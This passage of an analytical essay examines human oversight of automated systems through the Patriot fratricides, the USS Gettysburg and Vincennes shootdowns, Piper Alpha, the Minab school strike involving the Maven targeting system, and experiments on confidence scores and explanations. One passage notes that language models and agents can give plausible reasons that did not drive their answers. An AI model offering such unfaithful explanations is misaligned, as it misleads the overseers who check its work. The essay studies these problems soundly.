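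The actual record falls between the bottom two rows. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. That is 18 per cent of engagements, or one such engagement for every 20,500 sorties. The software may have mislabelled more aircraft that crews then chose not to shoot at. But if interference created the false track in the F/A-18 case, that error did not depend on how many friendly aircraft were flying.

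The share of false labels also depends on the type of missile. If the enemy had no anti-radiation missiles in use, every label of that kind was false, however good the software was. A crew that knew this could have held fire without knowing anything more about the Tornado. This reasoning doesn't apply to ballistic missiles, which were a real threat. With 31 per cent of labels false, the override threshold favours holding fire only if a missile that gets through does less than about half as much harm as losing an aircraft. Commanders feared chemical warheads, so a crew with nothing but the label would have been right to fire. To justify holding fire, it needed evidence that could distinguish false labels from real missiles.

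### What Patriot crews had learned to trust

Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could reasonably let the computer control the engagement, since few friendly objects would be at that altitude and a missed warhead would be catastrophic. Patriot operates lower, among aircraft. The Army introduced it in 1984 with guidance that units should not use automatic mode.

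That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army came to rely on the mode because Patriot appeared to succeed, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

Hawley's 2007 paper reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. This information did not reach the crews' training or procedures, so operators lacked an error rate that the Army could have given them. Patriot's organisational culture encouraged "trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised rote drills over judgment. Crews could pass these drills without ever having to decide that the system was wrong.

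Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right time. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, like Bainbridge, thinks it is unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance. He thinks a system overseen by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its rules on human control.

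Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he has a personal interest in being proved right. However, the Army's board and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training and the reliance on automation. None of them could measure how many lives better training would have saved. Even a crew with excellent judgment would have had little information to use, with no radio link, no IFF answer and a few seconds to decide.

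The Army later modified its training to include incidents like those of 2003, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He does not want people to approve every shot, because a large missile attack would overwhelm them. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, so the war did not show how much this restriction would have weakened missile defence.

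### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Twenty-one years later, the US Navy had better identification equipment and a shared data link, but the cruiser USS Gettysburg still shot down a friendly jet. The Gettysburg was responsible for air and missile defence in a group of ships led by the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The group had entered the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, with much of the text blacked out.

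The group operated under what Shukla calls "command by negation", in which subordinate commanders could act unless a superior stopped them. Shukla argues that this works only when commanders have a clear view of the battle and all the equipment works. But in the week before the shooting, the Gettysburg's watch log recorded an average of 11 IFF faults a day. In the five hours before the shooting, IFF failed and had to be reset five times, and nobody reported this to the strike group's staff. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift of operators took over without knowing about the fault.

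The crew also knew too little about the flights. On the evening of 21 December, carrier aircraft attacked Houthi targets. The Gettysburg's crew had a few printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for defensive patrols. According to Marine Corps Times, the ship lost Link 16 from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 UTC. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and the Navy reassigned some strike aircraft to air defence. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who raised his concern with his superiors.

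The strike aircraft were back on the carrier by 21:51, but some patrol and refuelling jets were still flying. People on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. At 23:23, the ship detected two tracks, which were F/A-18s returning to the carrier. According to Shukla, the leading jet was flying at 300 knots, had descended to about 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers.

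At 23:24, the Gettysburg announced by radio that it was engaging a numbered track, and launched a missile. About 40 seconds later it fired at the trailing jet. Marine Corps Times puts the launches about a minute later. The leading jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered both. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

Accounts differ on what saved the trailing jet. The Associated Press's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. According to the crew, quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. It is therefore unclear whether anyone successfully overrode the shot.

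### Five minutes without an order

Marine Corps Times reports that the strike group's legal officer saw signs at 23:25 that the supposed missile was a friendly aircraft. Someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, apparently an officer on the strike group's staff, gave no order to cease fire.

The Gettysburg fired at the trailing jet within the first minute, so most of that delay made no difference to it. An immediate order might have prevented the launch or broken off the attack, but a later one could have protected only the third jet and any other aircraft still in the air. The five minutes matter more as evidence of how slowly the staff understood what was happening. The Gettysburg's crew announced over the radio that the ship was firing missiles and gave a track number, but did not explain why they believed the track was hostile. To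 object at once, an officer would have had to connect that number with a jet that the carrier's controllers were bringing in to land.

According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigation found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the ship from firing at the trailing jet. He had the authority, and people on his ship knew that the jets were friendly. But the public accounts do not establish that he knew this during those 40 seconds. The War Zone reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so a prompt order might not have been enough.

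### Was the information missing or unused?

According to The War Zone, the investigation found that the captain's decision to fire was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* quotes the investigation's conclusion that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Investigators also said that the captain had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. These findings are compatible only if "available" includes information that the captain could have obtained but did not have in mind.

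Two false beliefs shaped the decision: that all friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF was working. A calculation shows how they combined. Suppose that a missile never answers an IFF challenge, that a friendly jet fails to answer a working system 2 per cent of the time, and that it fails to answer a faulty one half the time. A crew that believes everyone has landed might give a new track a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, while one that knows jets are due back might put it at 90 per cent. If no answer appears, the chance that the track is a missile is:

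| What the crew knows about flights | IFF works | IFF is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that everyone has landed | 99.8% | 95% |
| Knows that jets are due back | 85% | 18% |

The Gettysburg's operators thought their situation matched the top left cell, but it matched the bottom right. If they had corrected only one of their beliefs, a missile would still have been the more likely explanation. Even an 18 per cent chance of a missile is serious for a ship with hundreds of people on board, but a chance that low is also a strong reason to call the carrier before firing.

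Much of the missing information existed nearby. The carrier's controllers knew that the jets were returning. The Gettysburg's previous shift knew about the history of IFF faults, which was also recorded in the ship's log. The leading jet's speed and height should also have raised doubts, since a common type of anti-ship missile flies close to the water at nearly twice that speed. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have identified the jets as friendly, though the published accounts do not list them all.

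Other information was degraded or missing. A helicopter was landing on the Gettysburg, and the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shooting. The early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. The operators had not received the full flight plan, and the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships too.

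The investigation also concluded that sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as Task & Purpose reports. This conclusion about the group doesn't establish that any one person had enough information. On the public evidence, the strike group had the information, the Gettysburg had part of it, and the captain did not put it together before he fired. It is fairer to blame him for leaving known IFF faults unresolved over several days than for failing to work everything out in the final minute. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted that he had failed to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and insufficient practice.

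Investigators had separate evidence of what the operators believed about the flights and about IFF, so the finding of low situation awareness does not rest only on the bad decision. But the Navy removed so much from the published report that readers cannot check how well that evidence supports the criticism of the captain.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little training together, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" (speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake). Forceful backup can work only if the speaker knows something the captain doesn't. An operator who also believed that every jet had landed had no reason to object. Associated Press and Breaking Defense report that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on technology.

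### USS Vincennes, 1988

Relying less on technology would have been poor advice for the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But during a fight with Iranian gunboats, crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code.

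The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the captain of the Vincennes might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own data. The ship had the correct information, but people misread or misreported it. The Patriot crews relied too much on their system's classifications, while the captain received reports that contradicted sound data. A general instruction, whether to trust automation more or to trust it less, would therefore have helped one of these crews and harmed the other. Each crew needed to know which readings it could rely on at that moment. On the Vincennes, another check of the altitude would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

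## Knowledge held elsewhere in the organisation

The crew of the Vincennes had the airliner's true altitude on their own ship. In a larger organisation, the fact that would change a decision may be in another office, in a record the person with authority never opens. A 1988 fire on a North Sea oil platform is a well-documented case because a long public inquiry heard evidence from the survivors.

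### A pump without its safety valve

Piper Alpha, which Occidental Petroleum operated, had two pumps, A and B, that pushed light liquid hydrocarbons into the pipeline to shore. On 6 July 1988 the day shift shut down pump A for maintenance. A contractor's crew used the shutdown to remove the pump's pressure safety valve for testing. They could not refit it before their shift ended, so they closed the open pipe with a metal plate for the night.

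Pump B stopped at about 21:45, and the night shift could not restart it. They knew that pump A was out of service for maintenance that had not yet begun, so bringing it back seemed safe. An inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen reported in 1990 that they most probably tried to start pump A without knowing that its valve was missing. Liquid leaked past the plate, which was not tight, and the vapour exploded at about 22:00. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Cullen had to infer this sequence because important witnesses had died and most of the platform lay on the seabed.

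The operators were in an overseer's position, although starting a pump is not an override. They had the authority to leave the pump off but did not know the one fact that would have made them do so.

The platform had a permit system to prevent this kind of mistake. Each job needed a form describing the work, and operators were supposed to check the forms before putting equipment back into use. But the pump and its valve had separate permits, with no cross-reference between them. Once the contractors stopped for the night, their permit counted as suspended, and staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, away from the control room. The day shift also did not mention the valve at handover.

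The information was therefore written down on the same platform, but an operator would have looked for it only after suspecting a second permit. A tag on pump A's start control would have cost almost nothing, and anyone about to start the pump would have seen it, even without suspecting a problem.

Occidental had already had a warning in September 1987, when a worker died in an accident on Piper Alpha. The accident exposed weaknesses in both the permits and the handovers, according to Cullen, and the company's response did not fix them.

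### The platforms that kept producing

Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil into the same pipeline as Piper Alpha. Oil escaping on Piper fed the fire, and production on the other platforms probably added to the leak. At about 22:20 the gas pipeline from Tartan burst in the heat, and the fire grew much larger. Claymore kept producing oil until about 23:10.

Nobody could tell the managers of these platforms which pipes had broken, because the explosion had wrecked Piper's control room and cut communications that ran through the platform. Claymore's manager took steady pressure in the oil pipeline as a good sign, although his own platform's production was helping to maintain it. But the managers knew about Piper's distress calls, and people could see the fire from miles away.

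Each manager had formal authority to shut down his own platform, though popular accounts often describe them as waiting for permission from shore. Claymore's manager wanted to consult Occidental's staff in Aberdeen first, and lost production would have made a shutdown costly. Cullen concluded that the platforms should have stopped production earlier, and that their managers were ill-prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to theirs.

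Judging by the override threshold, the managers of the platforms connected to Piper seem to have known enough to shut down. If an unnecessary shutdown does a thousandth of the harm of feeding a fire on a crewed platform, a manager should shut down once he thinks there is more than about a 0.1 per cent chance that his oil is reaching the fire. A distress call from a burning platform on the same pipeline puts the chance above that. The night shift on Piper needed one more fact, but Claymore's manager mainly needed a standing order to stop production whenever a connected platform sent a distress call, so that he would not have to justify the cost. It is uncertain how many lives an earlier shutdown would have saved, because the gas pipelines would have taken hours to empty.

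### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli air strikes on Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg produced the two most detailed accounts. The Los Angeles Times also published them, as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (June 2026) and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026).

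The school's site had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. A Reuters report published by TimesLIVE, *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), found that the school had a website with dozens of photographs of the pupils and appeared in a local business listing. The school's coloured walls were visible in satellite images as early as 2018.

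In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a note about them in a digital tool. According to the June report in the Los Angeles Times, the tool was not linked to the official database the US uses to develop targets, and the note never reached military commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The report also cites an earlier New York Times account that an analyst noticed the building appeared to be a school and told one other person. It is unclear how plainly the note identified the building as a school.

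The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. It also holds the no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. Comparing a target with a no-strike list is therefore a weak check on an old classification, because a correction that never reaches the database will be missing from the no-strike list too.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for the database, gave US Central Command (Centcom) a code that still marked the building as part of the base. Just Security reports that officers at Centcom, which runs American operations in the Middle East, turned the code into coordinates without checking it against current imagery.

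According to the September report in the Los Angeles Times, the site then went into the Maven Smart System with its old classification. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs to help commanders plan operations and choose targets. The newspaper reported that the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day, then went through several stages of assessment. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

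Commanders kept the authority to reject any of these targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that humans still made the final decisions about what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express.

Reported death tolls vary. Bloomberg reported an estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people killed in June, then at least 123 children and more than 150 people in September. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died, and the Iranian Red Crescent counted 175 dead. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, while Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported a total of at least 168. Reuters had not independently confirmed the toll when it published its findings in March.

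### What the commanders had been told

Bloomberg reports that the analyst's remark never reached the people who could have acted on it, but CNN's sources describe commanders who had at least a general warning. Zachary Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* repeats CNN's earlier finding that senior commanders bypassed warnings in databases that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources attribute the decision to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets. Common Dreams, summarising the earlier CNN report, adds that senior officials received messages saying the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". The alerts were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

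By contrast, The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high from stage to stage. The two accounts may be compatible, because a warning that a record is old does not show that the building is a school, and the commanders who bypassed the warnings may not have been the people who assessed this site. The published evidence does not establish who saw which information.

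A general warning about the age of records can still be valuable. Suppose that 2 per cent of military sites a year change their use so much that an attack would be a mistake. A record checked a month ago then has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being wrong, and one checked seven years ago has a 13 per cent chance. If a list of 1,000 targets contains 500 of each, about 67 entries are wrong, and 66 of them are among the old ones. Reviewers with time for only 500 entries could cover those 66 errors if they could see the dates, but would reach only about 33 errors if they had to choose entries at random.

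If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew that many of their records might be wrong, but not which ones. That would have justified ordering a review of the old entries, though not cancelling every strike. If comparing an entry with a recent image takes 20 minutes, 20 analysts could review 500 entries in a little over eight hours. The real work may take much longer. When the US began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea in 2017, it also had to collect new imagery, and the most important updates took more than a year. For Minab, however, commercial satellite images already showed the walls and the playground.

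Military doctrine provides for such a review, called target vetting, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. Vetting is optional under the doctrine that Bloomberg saw, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether it started this formal process. Vetting might not have uncovered the 2019 remark, which was in an unlinked tool, but a recent image should have raised the same doubt.

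Another group might have noticed the school. The Pentagon had built up teams that map the civilians around a target and work out less dangerous ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of these teams, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. According to the September report in the Los Angeles Times, nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because officials had decided not to involve the teams in planning. Their reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and officials do not know whether the teams would have raised questions about the site.

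### Maven's part

People disagree about how much Maven contributed to the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that, according to former military officials, the compound had probably been on a target list the US has compiled over decades. If so, people had chosen it long before Maven ranked it.

Other reports give the software a larger role in the whole campaign. The Decoder reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, says that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. Neither figure shows what the software did with the school. Military Times also cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.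 That comparison has little bearing on Minab, because people gave Maven the wrong classification of the school and nobody reports that it misread an image.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg made the narrower criticism that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir replied that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contracts specify.

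Palantir's denial and the officials' criticism can both be correct, because software can work as its contract requires while its users believe it performs a check that it doesn't. Maven also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time for somebody to notice the mistake. On the present evidence, Maven did not create the error, but it probably made it less likely to be caught. A full inquiry report could change that assessment, especially if it explains what staff had learned about Maven's checks.

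### Approvals that rest on one record

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target. How much protection this provides depends on whether any of them consults a source other than the original record.

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 entries in a database are wrong, and that five reviewers check them in turn. If each reviewer uses separate evidence and catches 60 per cent of the errors that reach them, an average of about 0.1 errors get past all five. If only one reviewer looks outside the database and the others confirm that the paperwork matches it, an average of four errors get through, and all ten get through if nobody looks outside it.

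The commander sees five approvals whether the five checks were independent or all compared the target with the same database. If the checks were independent, an approved target has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong; otherwise the chance is still 1 in 100. A commander who wrongly assumes the checks were independent will underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

Reviewers can make the same mistake about each other. A reviewer who believes that earlier reviewers caught nearly all the errors has little reason to look for more, much as the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model investigates less when her subordinate is usually well informed. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) in March that it was still unclear who had failed to verify the data. There may be no single answer if several people each thought someone else had done so.

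Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the imagery and initial data a targeter receives are "just the start". An organisation can act on this by making each approver record what evidence they consulted and when it was collected. Five approvals based on one seven-year-old image would then be easy to spot. Keeping these records takes time, and hurried staff may copy the previous entry, so at least one approver should have to use a source outside the database.

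On Piper Alpha, too, the operators had a procedure that seemed to cover the danger. A permit for pump A described work that had not started, and it gave them no reason to look for another. In both cases the available record was more dangerous than an obvious gap would have been, because an operator who finds no permit for an out-of-service pump may start asking questions, and so may an officer who finds no classification for a building.

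### After the strike

Cooper ordered an investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. Centcom received the general's report in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the US elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November the Russian regional site 72news.ru, drawing on an article in The Atlantic, reported that officials had still not given a cause. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House armed services committee within 30 days of completion.

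Cohen reports that Centcom restricted the information from interviews with service members to a handful of officers, although his sources thought it could help commanders who were still launching strikes avoid mistakes. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the full review of imagery and intelligence that usually follows a noteworthy strike. A US official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. An independent investigation may well be better at establishing fault, but it does little to prevent further errors while its findings stay secret.

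Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have already caught some anomalies, according to one person familiar with the work cited in the Los Angeles Times report. Some users thought Maven already did this. If the functions only check the same database, they can find contradictions and old dates, but not a change that nobody has entered.

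The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April, updating a section on reducing civilian injuries and on criteria for positively identifying a target. In June it introduced an AI project similar to a proposal to check targets automatically against public sources such as Google Maps. Such a check would not depend on the military database and could have found the school's business listing. But it would miss civilian sites that no public map shows, and an adversary could add false listings. MARS, the more automated database that will replace MIDB, is years behind schedule.

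Linking the databases would show an analyst's remark to more people without obliging any of them to act on it. Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter in July asking Hegseth what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for someone to review the target afterwards. One possible rule would suspend a target after any remark suggesting civilian use, until a named person had looked at current evidence and recorded a decision. This would give the analyst a little of the commander's authority and delay some legitimate strikes when the remark was wrong. At Minab, the rule would have required someone to settle the question in 2019, when there was no war and plenty of time to look.

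## The system's own explanations and evidence from elsewhere

The analyst who wrote the 2019 note about the school at Minab had looked at the site, so the note could contradict the database. Most automated tools give their overseers information about the output itself, which is easier to supply. It may be a confidence score, highlighted features or written reasons. Researchers have tested how well each kind helps people catch wrong outputs.

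### What people add to automated advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, much as an overseer does under approval. To compare experiments with different scoring, the paper expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

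Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they must have changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding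 when to trust their own judgment.

An overseer who lowers accuracy may still be worth having. Suppose a person corrects 10 errors in every 100 hotel-review decisions but wrongly overrides 14 correct ones, lowering accuracy from 73 to 69 per cent. If an uncorrected error does ten times as much harm as a needless override, the person has prevented 100 units of harm and caused 14. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so these experiments cannot show whether oversight is worthwhile when one mistake does more harm than the other.

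Most of the experiments pooled in 2024 predate the wide use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems only, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. They found almost the same pattern in 420 papers: people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Humans also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage. Still, more capable AI does not seem to have made people better at deciding when to override it.

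### Confidence scores and highlighted words

Across the experiments pooled in 2024, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Many earlier studies had reported that explanations help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in those studies the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one, people alone identified deceptive reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent. Anything that makes people accept more advice from such an AI will raise their accuracy, even if it never helps them spot the AI's errors.

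Bansal and colleagues therefore chose an AI about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

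On the beer reviews, participants working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89 per cent of the time. When highlighted words were added as an explanation, the figure was 88 per cent, which was not a significant change. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

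The confidence scores contained useful information. For each kind of review, the researchers split the AI's 50 answers at its median confidence:

| AI's confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Below the median | 18 | 7 | 28% |

If low confidence counts as a flag, its hit rate is 7 out of 8 and its false-alarm rate is 18 out of 42, a ratio of about 2. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an override would need a ratio above 5.25. A participant who reversed every low-confidence answer would have done much worse than the AI, but one who concentrated on checking those 25 answers would have reviewed seven of the eight errors. A confidence score is therefore better for choosing which answers to check than for deciding which to override. It also needs to be calibrated, so that answers given 80 per cent confidence are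 right about 80 per cent of the time. The model's raw scores were not calibrated, and the researchers had to correct them first.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an explanation that changed with the AI's confidence, adding evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed less often with the AI's uncertain answers, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. To override the AI successfully, a person must find the right answer as well as doubt the AI's.

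The exception was the book reviews, where highlighting the words behind the AI's answer improved participants' accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were ones that most people working alone would have avoided. Participants may have seen several obvious errors and learned to be careful, especially as the experimenters told them after every answer whether they had been right. Few overseers get such prompt feedback.

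The 2026 update is somewhat more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave an explanation. However, they measured this gain against people working alone, and the AI was often the stronger partner, so explanations could produce the association merely by making people more likely to accept the AI's output. They also describe the analysis as exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

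### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

In August 2016 the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20. The tool used administrative records about the family to estimate the risk that the child would later go into care or be the subject of another call. Workers used the score to help decide which families to investigate. A fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool left out parts of some families' histories and showed scores that were too low or too high.

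De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that the workers should have seen. Most matched the displayed scores or were close to them. Where the two differed, the workers' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose displayed score was too low, and about 30 per cent of the rest.

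The outcomes suggest that the workers were right to do this. When they investigated families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, the county went on to provide services in more than half of the cases, compared with 15 per cent for other families in that range. (Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families that workers left alone.)

The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all calls with this mark, and 57 per cent of those that had it only because of a wrong score. At lower scores, overestimates made little visible difference. A caller's account may provide better evidence that a child is in danger than that a child is safe.

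The workers had listened to the call and could open the original records, which still contained the correct history. They could override a wrong score without noticing the fault, because someone who hears a teacher describe a child's bruises has a reason to investigate whatever the score is. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so people trained with the score from the start might do less well.

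De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed past decisions, so they could not vary one condition at a time. But they studied real calls and a real fault, which an experimenter could not ethically have created.

### Why an explanation repeats a faulty input

The hotline tool displayed a score without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought an explanation might have exposed the fault, but that workers might instead have trusted it and stopped looking at the original records.

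Suppose the tool had added, "Low score because there are no earlier referrals." If the database query had missed a family's three earlier referrals, this would still have described the calculation accurately. The tool would have produced the same sentence for a family with no earlier referrals. Because the explanation appears equally often with a true zero and a false one, its ratio of hits to false alarms is 1, and reading it should not change a worker's estimate of how likely that input is to be wrong. More detailed explanations and confidence scores have the same problem, because the software calculates them from the same zero.

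The sentence becomes useful when the worker can compare it with something else. The county's records contained hundreds of items for each call. If checking one takes ten seconds, checking 300 takes 50 minutes, which is more time than a hotline worker has. The worker can check the single item named in the explanation in ten seconds. The evidence of the error is in the original record, and the explanation helps the worker find it in the time available.

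This works only if the explanation includes the faulty input. In a score that adds up points, a zero adds nothing, so a list of the largest contributions would leave out the missing referrals. An explanation meant for checking should also list important items that the system found empty.

Explanations can help an overseer catch faulty rules more than faulty inputs. If the Dutch benefits official had seen that an applicant's nationality had raised the risk score, that would have been grounds to set the score aside without checking a single fact about the family. In such a case, the independent information is the overseer's own knowledge of which reasons are acceptable. But the explanation has to describe the real calculation. A language model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on its answer, and the reasoning traces of AI agents have the same problem.

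The effort of checking may explain some of the results in Bansal's experiment. Participants could compare a highlighted phrase with the rest of a book review in seconds. To check an argument about a logic question, they had to solve most of the question, so it was tempting to accept an argument that sounded right.

Gaube and colleagues write that explainability and information about uncertainty may be prerequisites for effective oversight. The hotline workers had neither and still improved on wrong scores, so they are not prerequisites for every overseer. They would more likely be necessary where the overseer has too little time to consult the original records unaided.

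### Facts that the model lacks

Psychologists considered the value of outside information well before these tools existed. *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* proposed that whether people or statistical models predict better depends on how much contextual information is available and to which of them.

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which an AI estimated house prices from a table of facts about each house. Participants saw the estimate and could look at a photograph the AI had not used before settling on a price. With the photograph, participants and the AI together were more accurate than either alone.

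Such a gain can come from the person and the AI making their large errors on different houses. Suppose the AI is wrong by $100,000 on a derelict house and $20,000 on an ordinary one, while a person with photographs is wrong by $30,000 on the derelict house and $90,000 on the ordinary one. Each has an average error of $60,000. Taking the better estimate for each house would reduce the average to $25,000. Hemmer and colleagues call this possible improvement inherent complementarity potential. The photograph increased both the potential and the part of it that participants achieved.

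In the second experiment, people and AI models classified images, and their joint result was better than either alone because their abilities differed. So a person without independent information can also catch errors by reading the same data differently, as a radiologist does when the scan is clear and the tool has misread it.

The important factor in both experiments is that the person and the system make different mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how their errors must be related for the pair to do better than either alone, and finds that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on a range of forecasting tasks. Prompts designed to make the models make different mistakes from people had little effect.

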